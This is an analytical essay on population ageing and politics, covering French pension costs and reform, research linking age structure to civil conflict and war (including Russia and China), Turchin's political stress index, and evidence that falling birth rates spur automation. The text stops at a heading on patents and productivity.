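The Conseil d'orientation des retraites (COR), an official council that monitors the pension system, publishes the figures needed to apply the pay-as-you-go formula to France. Its *Les résultats* (2026) gives 2.1 contributors per pensioner in 2002 and 1.8 in 2025, and projects 1.3 in 2070. French politicians usually say there were about four in 1960. That comparison is slightly misleading, because the post-war pension system was only 15 years old in 1960 and many old people had not contributed long enough for a full pension.

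In 2025 the average pension was 54.6 per cent of average earnings, and 30.6 million people in work supported 17.4 million pensioners. Pensions therefore cost the equivalent of 31 per cent of earnings (54.6 × 17.4 ÷ 30.6). If there had been four workers per pensioner, equally generous pensions would have cost less than 14 per cent of earnings.

| | Early 2000s | 2025 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors per pensioner | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
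| Average pension as a share of average earnings | 50.2% | 54.6% | 45.3% |
| Cost of pensions as a share of earnings | 24% | 31% | 35% |

The first column combines the number of contributors in 2002 with the relative pension in 2005, so its result is approximate. The last column depends on pensions falling well behind wages. COR expects the average pension to buy 11 per cent more in 2070 than it does now, while average earnings rise by 36 per cent. If pensions stayed at 54.6 per cent of earnings, the cost in 2070 would be 42 per cent.

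Payroll contributions from workers and employers cover only part of the 31 per cent. According to COR's *Synthèse* (2026), they brought in €277 billion of the system's €417 billion of revenue in 2025, and taxes and transfers from other public bodies supplied the rest. The official deficit was only €5.1 billion, or 0.2 per cent of GDP, partly because the state automatically covers any shortfall in its civil servants' pensions and COR counts those payments as revenue.

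### Longer lives, the baby boom, births and rules

Longer lives are probably the main reason the cost of pensions has risen since 1960. The normal pension age was then 65, and people who reached it could expect to live about 14 more years. Someone who retires today at 63, about the average age, can expect to live about 23 more. Roughly seven of the nine additional years come from longer lives and two from earlier retirement.

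The retirement of the baby boom explains much of the increase since the early 2000s. Births in France jumped from about 650,000 in 1945 to 840,000 in 1946 and stayed high until the early 1970s. The first of these large generations turned 60 in 2006. COR reports that between 2002 and 2025 the number of pensioners grew by 1.5 per cent a year and the average pension by 0.4 per cent a year after inflation, while the economy grew by only 1.2 per cent a year.

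The fall in births has so far had a smaller effect on the number of contributors per pensioner. France had roughly 760,000 births a year between 1975 and 2005, compared with about 850,000 during the baby boom. If births had stayed at the higher level, there would be 2.7 million more people in their twenties, thirties and forties. If three-quarters of them had jobs, France would have about 1.87 contributors per pensioner instead of 1.76, which would reverse about a third of the decline since 2002.

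The sharper drop in births since 2014 cannot have had any effect, because those children are still at school. The number of contributors was still growing when the governments fell. At an Assemblée nationale hearing on the birth rate, a witness said the main scheme for private-sector employees would reach a record 25 million contributors by the end of this decade, then level off, then decline slightly for the first time.

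France's pension rules are also generous. Its public and private pensions cost 14.3 per cent of GDP in 2021, compared with 12.3 per cent in Germany and about 12 per cent in Japan, although both have older populations. French governments lowered the pension age from 65 to 60 in the early 1980s and did not begin to raise it until the 2010 reform.

More recent reforms have mostly cut costs. The statistics office estimates, in a study cited by COR, that without the reforms since 1993, pensions would have cost another 3.7 per cent of GDP in 2018. The largest saving came from linking pensions to prices rather than wages. The average pension still rose relative to earnings, partly because newly retired women had worked longer than women who retired earlier, and partly because pension increases to compensate for high inflation after 2021 outpaced wages. In the table above, this rise accounts for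 about a third of the additional cost since the early 2000s, and the fall in contributors per pensioner accounts for the rest.

Low birth rates will matter far more later in the century. In 2026 COR lowered its fertility assumption from 1.8 to 1.45 children per woman. Its *Les écarts de dépenses, de ressources et de solde* (2026) calculates that this adds nothing to pension spending in 2030, 0.1 per cent of GDP in 2045 and 1.5 per cent in 2070. Higher assumed immigration offsets two-thirds of the 2070 increase.

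The council now projects a deficit of 2.4 per cent of GDP for that year. In 2025, when the projection was 1.4 per cent, Les Économistes atterrés, a group of left-wing economists, dismissed it as almost nothing in *Premiers elements sur le rapport du COR 2025* (2025). They also argued that nobody knows much about the economy 45 years ahead. They have a point about the uncertainty. COR's *La sensibilité des dépenses et du solde du système de retraite* (2026) finds that if output per hour grew by 1.0 per cent a year rather than 0.7, and wages kept pace, pension spending in 2070 would be lower by 0.8 per cent of GDP. Raising fertility to 1.7 would lower it by 1 per cent of GDP. A modest improvement in technology could therefore help almost as much as a large recovery in births, provided that the gains reach wages.

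### Young against old?

Polls in early 2023 found that around two-thirds of French adults opposed the reform, which placed almost all of the burden on people who were still working. Opposition was strongest among people of working age, while those over 65, whose pensions were safe, were about evenly divided. Macron relied on older voters. In the first round of the 2022 presidential election, he won about 40 per cent of those aged 70 and over, but only about 20 per cent of those under 25.

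Students and young workers marched alongside people in their fifties, so the protests did not become a conflict between generations. A higher pension age would have reduced what young workers pay towards pensions, but many young protesters objected to having to work longer themselves, or to the way Borne had passed the law.

Class and sex divided people over the reform at least as much as age did. A graduate who starts work at 24 has to work until 67 to complete 43 years of contributions, so a minimum age of 64 makes little difference. It matters more to people who started work younger, often in manual jobs, and to mothers whose additional pension credits would have given them a full pension at 62. The reform let some people who had started work very young retire earlier, but this did not satisfy the unions.

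The complaint that younger workers bear the cost became much more prominent in 2025. Social media users invented "Nicolas", an overtaxed man of about 30 whose wages pay for a retired couple's holidays. Bayrou also accused politicians of loading debt onto the young for the comfort of "boomers".

The complaint is partly true. Pensioners had an average standard of living of €2,473 a month in 2023, practically the same as the whole population's €2,468. These figures adjust for household size but not for housing. Pensioners more often own their homes, and when COR includes the rent they save, their standard of living is 6.5 per cent above the average. COR projects that today's young workers will do less well in retirement, with pensioners' standard of living falling to about 90 per cent of the average by 2070. In a 2020 survey, nearly half of people under 34 expected to receive no pension or only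 a very small one, which is much gloomier than COR's projections.

Parliament has repeatedly protected current pensioners. Barnier and Bayrou both tried to limit pension increases but lost office before they could. In October 2026 the Assembly overwhelmingly rejected a plan to trim a tax allowance for pensioners, according to *Retraites* (Chauvin, 2026). The argument that old voters protect their own benefits fits France better than Japan, where parliament agreed to let pensions fall relative to wages.

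Suspending the reform also favours older people, in this case those close to retirement. It lets people born between 1964 and 1968 retire about three months earlier than the 2023 law allowed. The minimum age is still 64 for everyone born later, so younger workers gain nothing, but they help pay for the suspension. COR puts the cost at about €1.8 billion a year until 2032. *Gel de la réforme des retraites* (Carbonnet, 2026) reports a debate in which the Senate's budget rapporteur called the suspension a very expensive gift.

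Younger and older generations in France have conflicting interests over pensions, but this has not become a political conflict between them. The left and the National Rally both compete for workers' votes by promising earlier retirement, and no large party campaigns for lower pensions on behalf of the young.

### The German revolt of 2025

In Germany, by contrast, young politicians openly challenged their own government over pensions. The coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats under Friedrich Merz planned to keep the standard pension at 48 per cent of the average wage until 2031. The plan set aside the 2004 demographic adjustment, which would have let pensions fall behind wages.

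Eighteen younger Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, known as the Young Group, accepted the guarantee until 2031 but objected that later adjustments under the bill would start from the protected level rather than the lower one that pensions would otherwise have reached. The group estimated the additional cost at more than €115 billion by 2040. The coalition had a majority of only 12 seats, so the group had enough votes to defeat the bill.

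Merz promised a commission on wider pension reform, and most of the rebels gave way. On 5 December 2025 the bill passed with the votes of slightly more than half of all Bundestag members. The Left party had announced that it would abstain, which removed most of the danger of defeat.

This was a clearer conflict between generations than any in the French parliament, since the rebels argued explicitly for the interests of younger taxpayers. It also took place in a country where fertility has mostly been between 1.3 and 1.6 children per woman since the 1970s, well below the French rate. Yet the dispute stayed largely inside one party, and the government survived it.

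### A parliament without a majority

France's history suggests that ageing is not enough to bring down a government. In 2010 President Nicolas Sarkozy raised the pension age from 60 to 62. More than a million people demonstrated on the largest protest days, about as many as in 2023 by police counts, but Sarkozy had a majority in parliament and the law passed. In 1995 three weeks of strikes forced the prime minister, Alain Juppé, to abandon changes to public-sector pensions, but he stayed in office until 1997. The population was younger then, but by 2010 pensions were already under considerable strain and the baby boomers were retiring in large numbers.

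Other European countries have set higher pension ages than France without a comparable crisis. Germany decided in 2007 to raise its pension age to 67, and Denmark voted in 2025 to raise its to 70 by 2040. Both governments had majorities for these changes.

Macron's methods made the conflict worse. His government put the pension reform into a budget bill, which limited the time for debate, and then used Article 49.3 of the constitution to pass it without a vote in the Assembly. Both steps were legal, and governments had used Article 49.3 about a hundred times since 1958. But opponents who might have accepted losing a vote could now object that none had been held. Macron also chose to dissolve the Assembly in 2024, and the Assembly elected that year brought down the Barnier and Bayrou governments. Anger over pensions may have added to the National Rally's vote in that election, but immigration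 and the cost of living also mattered.

Distrust of the government was widespread before the reform. The "yellow vest" protests of 2018 and 2019, which began over a fuel tax, were more violent than those of 2023 and had little to do with ageing. People who already believe that politicians ignore them are unlikely to accept two more years of work just because the government says the money is running out.

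Ageing did help create the budget problem that these weak governments had to solve. Between 2002 and 2019 pension spending rose by 2 per cent of GDP and total public spending by 1.4 per cent, so pensions account for more than the whole increase. They now make up almost a quarter of public spending, and any prime minister looking for large savings has to consider them. A government with a majority could probably have made those savings, as Sarkozy did. Lecornu instead gave some of them up to stay in office. Suspending the reform costs less than half of one per cent of the yearly pension bill, but it mattered in October 2025 because he needed the Socialists' votes.

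## Age structure and political violence, with Russia and China as tests

The upheavals in Japan, Sweden and France took place in elections, parliaments and street protests, and even South Korea's martial law lasted only a few hours. Civil wars happen mostly in countries with high birth rates, so researchers who study age and violence have worried more about populations that are too young than too old.

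### Young populations and civil war

Henrik Urdal of the Peace Research Institute Oslo carried out one of the most influential tests of this idea in *The Devil in the Demographics* (2004). He looked at nearly every country and colony in each year from 1950 to 2000 to see when a state at peace entered armed conflict with rebels. He counted any conflict that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year, and found 207 outbreaks. The average chance of an outbreak was a little over 2 per cent a year.

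Urdal measured the youth bulge as the share of people aged 15 to 24 among everyone aged 15 or over. His model has the form

log odds of an outbreak = *a* + *b* × youth share + the effects of other factors

The other factors include infant mortality (as a measure of poverty), population size, type of government, recent economic growth and earlier conflicts. Among independent countries, *b* was 0.066, so each additional percentage point in young people's share of the adult population raised the odds of an outbreak by about 7 per cent. Urdal calculated that a country where young people made up 35 per cent of adults, as they did in much of Africa, had about three times the risk of a typical rich country, where they made up about 15 per cent. Urdal's *A Clash of Generations* (2012) gives lower figures from a revised version of the study, with an increase of just over 4 per cent per point and two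 and a half times the risk.

A large young generation could make war more likely in two ways. Rebel leaders can easily recruit young men with poor prospects, because these men give up little by joining. Young men may also have more to resent, since they compete with unusually many others for jobs and university places.

Two well-known studies of civil war found no such effect, apparently because they divided the number of young people by the whole population, including children. Two countries could each have 20 per cent of their population aged 15 to 24 but different shares of children. If children under 15 make up 45 per cent of the first country and 25 per cent of the second, young people are 36 per cent of those aged 15 and over in the first (20 ÷ 55) and 27 per cent in the second (20 ÷ 75). Dividing by the whole population hides this difference. When Urdal tried that measure on his own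 data, his result was no longer statistically significant.

The link between a large share of young people and political violence disappears in Urdal's data for 1990 to 2000. According to slides on his revised study published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the result is robust for low-intensity conflict but not for full-scale civil war. Urdal and a colleague also studied 55 large cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and found that a large share of young men generally made neither violent nor peaceful unrest more likely. But Weber (2019), in *Age structure and political violence*, tracked changes within 183 countries from 1996 to 2015 and found that deaths from terrorism and internal conflict generally fell as a country's share of young people fell. This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, because lasting differences between them cannot explain it.

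Falling birth rates may reduce the risk of conflict even while the young generation is still large. Urdal and Bo Malmberg studied 175 states from 1950 to 2007 and found that youth bulges were associated with more conflict where the number of children was still growing fast, but found no significant link where fertility had dropped sharply. A possible reason is that families with fewer children can save more, which helps the economy create jobs for the young. Urdal used UN population projections to estimate that the risk of conflict in sub-Saharan Africa could fall by 40 per cent by 2050.

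### Wars that do not fade with age

Youth bulges seem to make non-ethnic civil wars more likely, but not ethnic ones (Yair and Miodownik, *Youth bulge and civil war*, 2016). Yair and Miodownik argue that a youth bulge leads to war by worsening young people's economic prospects, which is presumably a weaker motive in a war over language, religion or territory. But in 1998 the State Failure Task Force, a research group working for the US government, found that youth bulges did make ethnic conflict more likely, though critics objected to how it chose its cases.

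The American demographer Richard Cincotta, a former adviser to US intelligence agencies, has become less confident that age structure can predict conflict. In *Age-structure and Intra-state Conflict* (2018), he still finds that rebels rarely start a war for control of the government in a peaceful country with a median age above 30. But separatist wars have continued or restarted in India, Turkey, Israel, Thailand and Myanmar as their populations matured. Wars have also spread between neighbouring young countries, as in the Sahel. In 2013 a group in Oslo forecast, partly from age structure, that the share of countries in conflict would slowly decline or stay level, but by 2016 it had risen sharply.

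The wars that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union also took place in countries with few young people, as Urdal acknowledges. Most were ethnic or territorial. Low fertility therefore does little to protect an ageing country with a separatist region from such wars.

### Forecasts from median age

Cincotta also used age to forecast democracy. Since the early 1970s, countries have most often become stable liberal democracies when their median age was about 29. In 2007, at the US National Intelligence Council, he and a colleague combined this pattern with UN projections to forecast which countries would gain or lose liberal democracy between 2010 and 2020. In *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy* (2021), Cincotta compares the forecasts with the results. He counts a country as a liberal democracy if Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political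 rights and civil liberties, classes it as Free.

| Countries | Forecast for 2010–2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya, Egypt | At least one becomes Free | Tunisia did, in 2014 |
| Ecuador, Colombia, Venezuela | At least one becomes Free | None did |
| Benin, Ghana, Mali | All cease to be Free | Benin and Mali did, Ghana did not |

In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Life Begins After 25* (2012), Cincotta recalls presenting the North African forecast to Middle East specialists in 2008. Almost all of them rejected it, and some laughed at the idea of regime change in Tunisia. He deserves credit for seeing a possibility that they missed, but the forecast was fairly easy to fulfil. If each of the five countries had an independent one-in-ten chance of becoming Free, there was a 41 per cent chance that at least one would (1 − 0.9⁵). Tunisia's democracy also did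 not last. President Kais Saied dismissed the government in July 2021 and went on to rule by decree.

Cincotta had expected democracies in older countries to be fairly secure, but during the decade Hungary, Serbia, Montenegro and Ukraine all lost their Free rating, and the United States received a lower score. Median age predicted the weakness of democracies with young populations better than the strength of those with older ones.

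### Do ageing countries start fewer wars?

*The Demographic Transition Theory of War* (Brooks, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) tested whether ageing reduces conflict between states as well as within them. The study examined pairs of countries from 1960 to 2001. Full-scale wars between states are too rare for reliable statistics, so it included smaller clashes in which a state used force. For each pair, it used the age structure of the country less advanced in the demographic transition, assuming that this country largely determines the risk of conflict.

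Brooks, Brooks and colleagues found in *Why Old Societies are the Most Peaceful* that conflict was most likely at a median age of around 20. They put the risk about a quarter to a third below that peak in countries with a median age above 30, a life expectancy above 75 and a fertility rate below two.

One of the four, Mark Haas of Duquesne University, developed the argument in a book, *The Geriatric Peace* (2025). *The Coming Pax Geriatrica* (Haas 2025), an essay adapted from the book, argues that ageing slows economic growth, which leaves governments less money for war, and that pensions and health care compete with the military for funds. Haas reports that governments are significantly less likely to start a military dispute once social welfare takes more than 25 per cent of their spending. Recruits also become scarce. East Asia will have 42 per cent fewer people aged 18 to 23 in 2050 than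 in 2020, and Europe 17 per cent fewer. An army short of recruits must either lower its standards or pay its soldiers more, which leaves less money for weapons.

Haas also expects older populations to prefer peace. In surveys since the early 1960s, older Americans have consistently been the most wary of using military force. Older Chinese people were also less willing than younger ones to send troops. Parents of an only child may be especially afraid of losing that child in a war.

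Haas adds that in the states that started violent conflicts between 2012 and 2023, people aged 65 and over made up an average of 5 per cent of the population, about half the world average. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because countries with young populations also tend to be poorer and less democratic.

Cincotta (2019), in *Article Review 126*, praises the original study but raises several problems. Even at its peak, the risk was only about 4 conflicts per 1,000 yearly observations, so age does little to predict a particular war. The study also can't show which of the explanations is right, or how much each contributes. Finally, the risk of war drops at roughly the median age at which countries tend to become liberal democracies, and political scientists have long observed that democracies rarely fight each other. Ageing may partly explain that peace, or democracy may partly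 explain why older countries look peaceful.

The data also end in 2001, when Japan's median age was about 41. It is now close to 50, and nobody has statistics on how a world of countries that old behaves.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia had a median age of about 40 and a fertility rate of about 1.4 when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Annual births had fallen from 2 million in 1990 to 1.2 million in 1999, so young men were unusually scarce. On most of the measures in the study by Brooks and colleagues, Russia was well within the peaceful range.

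A single war does not refute a claim about probabilities, and Brooks and colleagues had treated Russia with caution before the invasion. They pointed out that many Russian men die in middle age, which slows the ageing of the workforce and keeps pension costs down. Haas argues that a shortage of good soldiers has since made the war harder for Russia to win.

The shortage made the war more expensive. Russia called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, recruited prisoners and later offered volunteers signing bonuses worth more than a year's average wage. But Vladimir Putin appears to have expected victory within days or weeks, so the difficulty of replacing soldiers in a long war is unlikely to have deterred him. As the war dragged on, oil and gas revenue helped pay for the bonuses.

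Russian attitudes fit the theory worse. In surveys by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, older people have generally supported the war more than younger people have. Polls in a country that punishes dissent are unreliable, and older Russians get more of their news from state television. Even so, the age difference is the reverse of the American one, which suggests that aging does not make people more peaceful in every country.

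Ukraine also had very few young people, and its government tried to protect them. It conscripted only men aged 27 and over until 2024, when it lowered the minimum age to 25. This fits Haas's argument that countries with few children are more afraid of losing them, but the policy affected how Ukraine defended itself once attacked rather than whether there was a war.

Some writers have instead attributed the aggression to Russia's demographic decline, describing the country as a "dying bear" that lashes out as it weakens. Cincotta was sceptical of this explanation even before the invasion. He recalls that around 2000, analysts cited Russia's falling population and poor health as reasons it could not become a great power again. When Russia became more aggressive, some of them used the same decline to explain why.

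### China's shrinking families

China's statistics bureau counted 7.92 million births in 2025, less than half the number in 2016. The population fell for the fourth year in a row, to about 1.405 billion. It would eventually settle at about 673 million by Fernández-Villaverde and Guner's rough method, which multiplies yearly births by 85.

The economist Nancy Qian writes in *The Crisis of the Chinese Family* (Kellogg Insight, 2025) that after decades of strict limits on births, many young Chinese adults are only children whose parents are also only children. One person may therefore be the only descendant of two parents and four grandparents, who may need money, physical care and company. Pensions are small, especially in the countryside, and China is much poorer than Japan or South Korea. Qian puts median disposable income in 2022 at about $17 a day in urban areas and $7.60 in rural ones.

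Qian warns that these economic and social problems "can easily spiral into political instability". There have been some protests, but these did not come close to threatening the government. Haas describes yearly demonstrations in Beijing during the 2010s by parents who had lost their only child and wanted the state to support them in old age. In 2023 thousands of retired people protested in Wuhan against cuts to their medical benefits.

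In 2025 China also began to raise its retirement age, which will rise from 60 to 63 for men over 15 years. France had huge protests over a smaller increase, but China had none on that scale. The lack of similar protests is poor evidence that Chinese workers accepted the change, because the government censors complaints and arrests organisers. But it suggests that an authoritarian state can impose the costs of an ageing population for a time without visible unrest.

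### Would a weakening China strike early?

Ageing has not yet forced China to spend less on its armed forces. According to Haas, Chinese spending on pensions and health care rose from 4.4 per cent of GDP in 2009 to 8 per cent in 2020, and may reach about 20 per cent in 2050. The official military budget has still been growing by around 7 per cent a year.

China is not about to run out of potential soldiers either. About 4.1 million of the babies born in 2025 were boys. The armed forces take in roughly 400,000 recruits a year, so at that rate they would need about one in ten of the men turning 20 in 2045. South Korea already needs nearly all of its young men. China does have trouble finding skilled soldiers, as Haas notes, but this has as much to do with education and competing jobs as with the number of births.

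Hal Brands and Michael Beckley think decline could make China more dangerous. bne IntelliNews' *Why global population collapse will keep the wars coming* summarises their argument that an ageing, slowing power may attack before its advantage disappears. Their examples are Germany in 1914 and Japan in the late 1930s, which they see as powers whose rise was stalling. If Chinese leaders expect their country's share of world output to shrink, they might likewise prefer to attack Taiwan sooner rather than later.

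The examples support only part of this argument. Germany in 1914 and Japan in the 1930s had young, growing populations. German leaders worried about Russia's growing army, and Japanese leaders about access to oil and other raw materials. These cases may show that fear of future weakness can lead to war, but they do not show that ageing produces that fear. They fit equally well with the theory that young countries are more warlike.

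Haas accepts that leaders might see a closing window of opportunity, but expects an older public to hold them back. In slides for Russia's Gaidar Institute, he also listed the danger that governments might start wars to divert attention from the problems of ageing.

Whether China's window is closing depends on which rival its leaders have in mind. The United States is ageing more slowly than China, and Haas argued in *A Geriatric Peace* that global ageing would therefore help preserve American dominance. But Andrew Oros, who studies ageing and security in Asia, points out in Washington College Magazine's *Washington Insider* that America's allies will reach critical stages of ageing before its adversaries do. Taiwan's birth rate is even lower than China's, so a Chinese leader who compared China only with Taiwan would have little demographic reason to hurry.

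### Drones and the need for young men

Cheap drones have already made armies less dependent on infantry. Ukraine used them to hold a long front with too few soldiers, and by 2025 officials on the Ukrainian side attributed most Russian casualties to drones. Drone pilots do not have to be young, male or especially fit. South Korea, whose pool of conscripts will roughly halve by the 2040s, hopes drones will reduce its need for infantry too.

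Haas thinks the reduction in personnel will be limited because soldiers still have to hold captured territory and fight insurgents. He also cites the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress and reported in 2022 that uncrewed aircraft would probably need at least as many personnel as crewed ones. That objection is weaker for the small drones common in Ukraine, which one or two people can operate, but armies also need people to repair drones, supply them and adapt them to enemy jamming.

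The weapons could weaken several of the restraints in Haas's theory. A government that sends machines needs fewer recruits and has fewer deaths to justify to soldiers' parents, and cheap machines put less strain on its budget. The benefit is greatest for a country that mainly wants to destroy targets from a distance. The United States has a median age of about 39, yet in February 2026 it joined Israel in a war on Iran that began with air strikes. An ageing country may therefore still be able to attack its neighbours long after it can no longer occupy them.

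### Turchin's index of political stress

Peter Turchin, a former ecologist who builds mathematical models of history, offers a theory in which ageing can both calm and destabilise a country. He and other researchers developed it from the work of the sociologist Jack Goldstone. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, compares a revolution to an earthquake. Nobody can predict the event that triggers it, but pressure builds up slowly enough to measure. He calculates that pressure as

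political stress = mass mobilisation × elite competition × state fiscal distress

Each term is itself a product:

- Mass mobilisation = (1 ÷ relative wage) × urban share of the population × share of the population aged 20 to 29. The relative wage is a typical worker's wage divided by GDP per head.
- Elite competition = (1 ÷ relative elite income) × number of elites per government post. It rises when too many rich or highly educated people compete for money and power.
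- State fiscal distress = (public debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government.

Falling births eventually reduce the share of the population aged 20 to 29. They can also raise government debt, because fewer workers pay for each pensioner. If the share in their twenties falls from 18 to 12 per cent while debt rises from 80 to 120 per cent of GDP, mass mobilisation falls by a third and fiscal distress rises by half. Because the two are multiplied, political stress does not change (⅔ × 1½ = 1).

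Public debt can change far more than the share of people in their twenties. That share was about 18 per cent in the United States in 1980 and is about 10 per cent in Japan today, while public debt can triple or quadruple in a few decades. Heavy debt need not bring unrest, as in Japan, though the theory allows for this if wages and elite competition are favourable.

A smaller workforce might reduce stress in another way. In Turchin's model, a surplus of workers holds down wages, and the gains go to employers and owners. More people then become rich and seek positions of power. The number of elites relative to the population, *e*, changes at the rate

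d*e*/d*t* = *μ* × (*w*₀ − *w*) ÷ *w*

where *w* is the relative wage, *w*₀ is the level at which the elite stops growing and *μ* sets the speed. If scarce workers can demand higher pay, *w* rises, which reduces mass mobilisation and slows the growth of the elite. If machines replace the missing workers and wages lag behind output, *w* falls and both pressures increase.

In 2010 Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the following decade. He also expected a separate cycle of violence, which had peaked in America around 1870, 1920 and 1970, to peak again around 2020. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) checked the main forecast against an international database of protests. Anti-government demonstrations and riots in the United States and Britain had declined for decades, but became roughly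 ten times as frequent after 2010. They also increased sharply in France, Italy and Spain. The data stop in 2018, before the mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

Turchin correctly predicted that instability would rise, at a time when recent trends pointed the other way. But he did not say how much to expect, and most of what followed was fairly mild compared with the revolutions and civil wars his theory is meant to explain. In the United States after 2010, peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots. The similar timing in five countries also suggests a common cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media, rather than pressures that built up separately in each.

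Few researchers have tested the theory. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research in Turchin's field, found 35 works mainly about the theory, of which only two were designed to test it. One was Turchin and Korotayev's own assessment.

Turchin also divides the number of people in their twenties by the whole population, the kind of measure that Urdal and Cincotta reject. The choice probably made little difference to the American forecast, because people in their twenties were about 14 per cent of the US population in both 2000 and 2020. Most of the stress Turchin calculated came from lagging wages, competition within the elite, public debt and distrust of the government.

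## Do fewer young workers speed up automation?

In Turchin's model, a smaller workforce makes a country more stable if scarce workers can demand higher pay, but not if machines replace them and wages fall behind output. Some economists, however, think that a shortage of young workers pushes firms to automate, and that automation makes the remaining workers productive enough to earn more. If so, low birth rates would not cause the slow growth that might make voters resentful.

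When fewer young people enter the workforce, employers compete for them and their pay rises. A machine that does the work of two employees then saves more money, so firms buy more machines and engineers earn more by designing them. Output per worker rises, so total output falls proportionally less than the number of workers, if it falls at all.

The economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that expensive labour leads inventors to look for ways to save it. H. J. Habakkuk used this idea in 1962 to explain why nineteenth-century America, where workers were scarce, adopted labour-saving machines faster than Britain. But automation can also follow a labour shortage when pay hardly rises. In 1964 the United States ended a programme that had brought in Mexican farm workers, partly to raise American farm wages. Michael Clemens and two colleagues found that farmers turned to machines instead, and wages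 did not measurably rise.

### When scarcity encourages invention

In 2010 Daron Acemoglu of MIT showed that a shortage of workers encourages technology that replaces them and discourages technology that makes them more useful. When builders can't find enough workers, inventors have more reason to design a bricklaying robot but less reason to design a better power drill, because there are fewer people to use it.

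Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, use a version of this model to work out when losing young workers would raise a country's total output. Their result is

percentage change in output from 1 per cent more young workers = *s* × (1 − *a* ÷ *b*)

Here *s* is the share of output that young workers receive as wages. The term *a* is the percentage by which 1 per cent more technology reduces the output of one additional young worker, and *b* is the percentage by which the same increase reduces the benefit of adding still more technology. If *s* is 0.6 and *a* is half of *b*, losing 10 per cent of young workers reduces output by about 3 per cent, rather than the 6 per cent expected if technology did not respond. If *a* equals *b*, output does not change, and if *a* is larger than *b*, output rises. If technology complements labour, *a* is negative and output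 falls by more than 6 per cent.

In the model, losing workers can raise total output because too few machines are developed before the shortage. The companies that develop machines receive only part of the benefit, so they develop fewer than would be best. A labour shortage pushes them closer to the best level.

In the model, automation can cancel some or even all of the pay rise that young workers get from being scarce. When machines take over some of their tasks, young workers crowd into the tasks that remain, and each additional worker is worth less to an employer. The gains go to the owners of the machines and to older, skilled workers, whose jobs the model assumes machines cannot do.

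Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tested the link between ageing and automation in 2022. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, ageing countries and ageing local labour markets in the United States adopted robots and other automation faster. The effect was strongest in industries that employ many young and middle-aged people, who do more of the manual work that industrial machines can take over. Robots do not always save labour, since the Japanese nursing homes that used them took on more staff. A country with many robots has not necessarily had faster growth across its whole economy.

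### Birth rates in 1950 and growth since 1970

Acemoglu and colleagues looked for the effect on growth in countries and in 722 American commuting zones, areas where most residents both live and work. They measured the birth rate as births per 100 people because the total fertility rate is not available for the commuting zones. The world's birth rate by this measure fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025.

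They compared birth rates in 1950 with growth from 1970 to 2020, because children born in 1950 reached working age around 1970. A country's current age structure would be a poor guide to cause and effect, since prosperous places attract young migrants and help people live longer. Past births avoid much of this problem, because parents in 1950 could hardly have known how the economy would grow after 1970. The basic model is

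growth in output per working-age adult = a constant + *β* × birth rate 20 years before the period + the effects of initial output per working-age adult and the initial numbers of younger and older workers

In the researchers' headline estimate, output per working-age adult (aged 20 to 70) was 26.8 per cent higher in 2020 for every one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950. That figure is actually in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes but understate large increases. In the main table, which covers 107 countries, the estimate is 23 log points, or about 26 per cent.

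The birth rate in 1950 was 1.6 points lower in the United States than in Mexico. According to the model, this gap explains about three-quarters of the difference between the two countries' yearly growth over the next half-century, after allowing for their different starting points.

The timing fits the explanation, because birth rates made no clear difference to output per working-age adult before the children reached 20. The gap then opened gradually, reaching 22 log points after 20 years and 29 after 40. But the estimates shrink when the researchers allow for other differences between countries. The table shows the estimated gain in log points from a birth rate one point lower, with approximate 95 per cent margins of error.

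| What the model also allows for | Output, countries, 1970–2020 | Output, countries, two 25-year periods | Wages, US areas, two 30-year periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 23 ± 22 | 22 ± 10 | 11 ± 4 |
| Education | 17 ± 22 | 18 ± 10 | 12 ± 4 |
| World or US region | 17 ± 24 | 15 ± 12 | 10 ± 4 |
| All available controls | 4 ± 24 | 11 ± 12 | 8 ± 2 |
| Each place's own trend | not possible | 9 ± 16 | 9 ± 4 |

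The economics blogger Noah Smith sees this shrinkage as a warning that differences researchers cannot measure might account for the rest of the result. He notes that the study leaves out political and economic institutions, which Acemoglu has spent much of his career describing as the main cause of prosperity. Acemoglu and colleagues reply in the paper that using every control at once leaves too little variation to estimate the effect over 50 years. Both points are fair, so the comparison between countries is suggestive at best.

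The study found no effect on total output. Its estimate is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error ranges from 22 per cent lower output to 30 per cent higher for each one-point fall in the birth rate. Smith therefore argues that the researchers should say they could not find a negative effect, not that there was none.

### Wages in American cities

The American evidence is stronger because the estimates are more precise and hold up better with added controls. For each birth fewer per 100 people in 1950, a city's wages grew by about 8 per cent more between 1970 and 2020. The wage figures are adjusted for the mix of workers by age, sex, race and education, so a city's wages do not appear to rise simply because its workforce becomes older or better educated.

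Smith doubts that birth rates caused the difference. Boston, New York and San Francisco had low birth rates in the 1940s and fast wage growth after 1970, but they also attracted talented people and knowledge industries from the rest of the country. If an ambitious engineer leaves Gary, Indiana, for Boston, average wages rise in Boston and fall in Gary even if neither place automates. Adjusting for education only partly corrects for this, because people with the same degree can differ greatly in skill. A company can also invent a robot in Boston and install it in Gary, so a local labour shortage need not lead to local automation.

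The paper contains a partial answer. The effect remains when the researchers allow each area to have its own long-run trend. This adjustment would remove a steady advantage, such as Boston's universities, but not one that grew after 1970, when, according to research Smith cites, the sorting of talent between cities began to widen regional income differences.

### Patents and productivity

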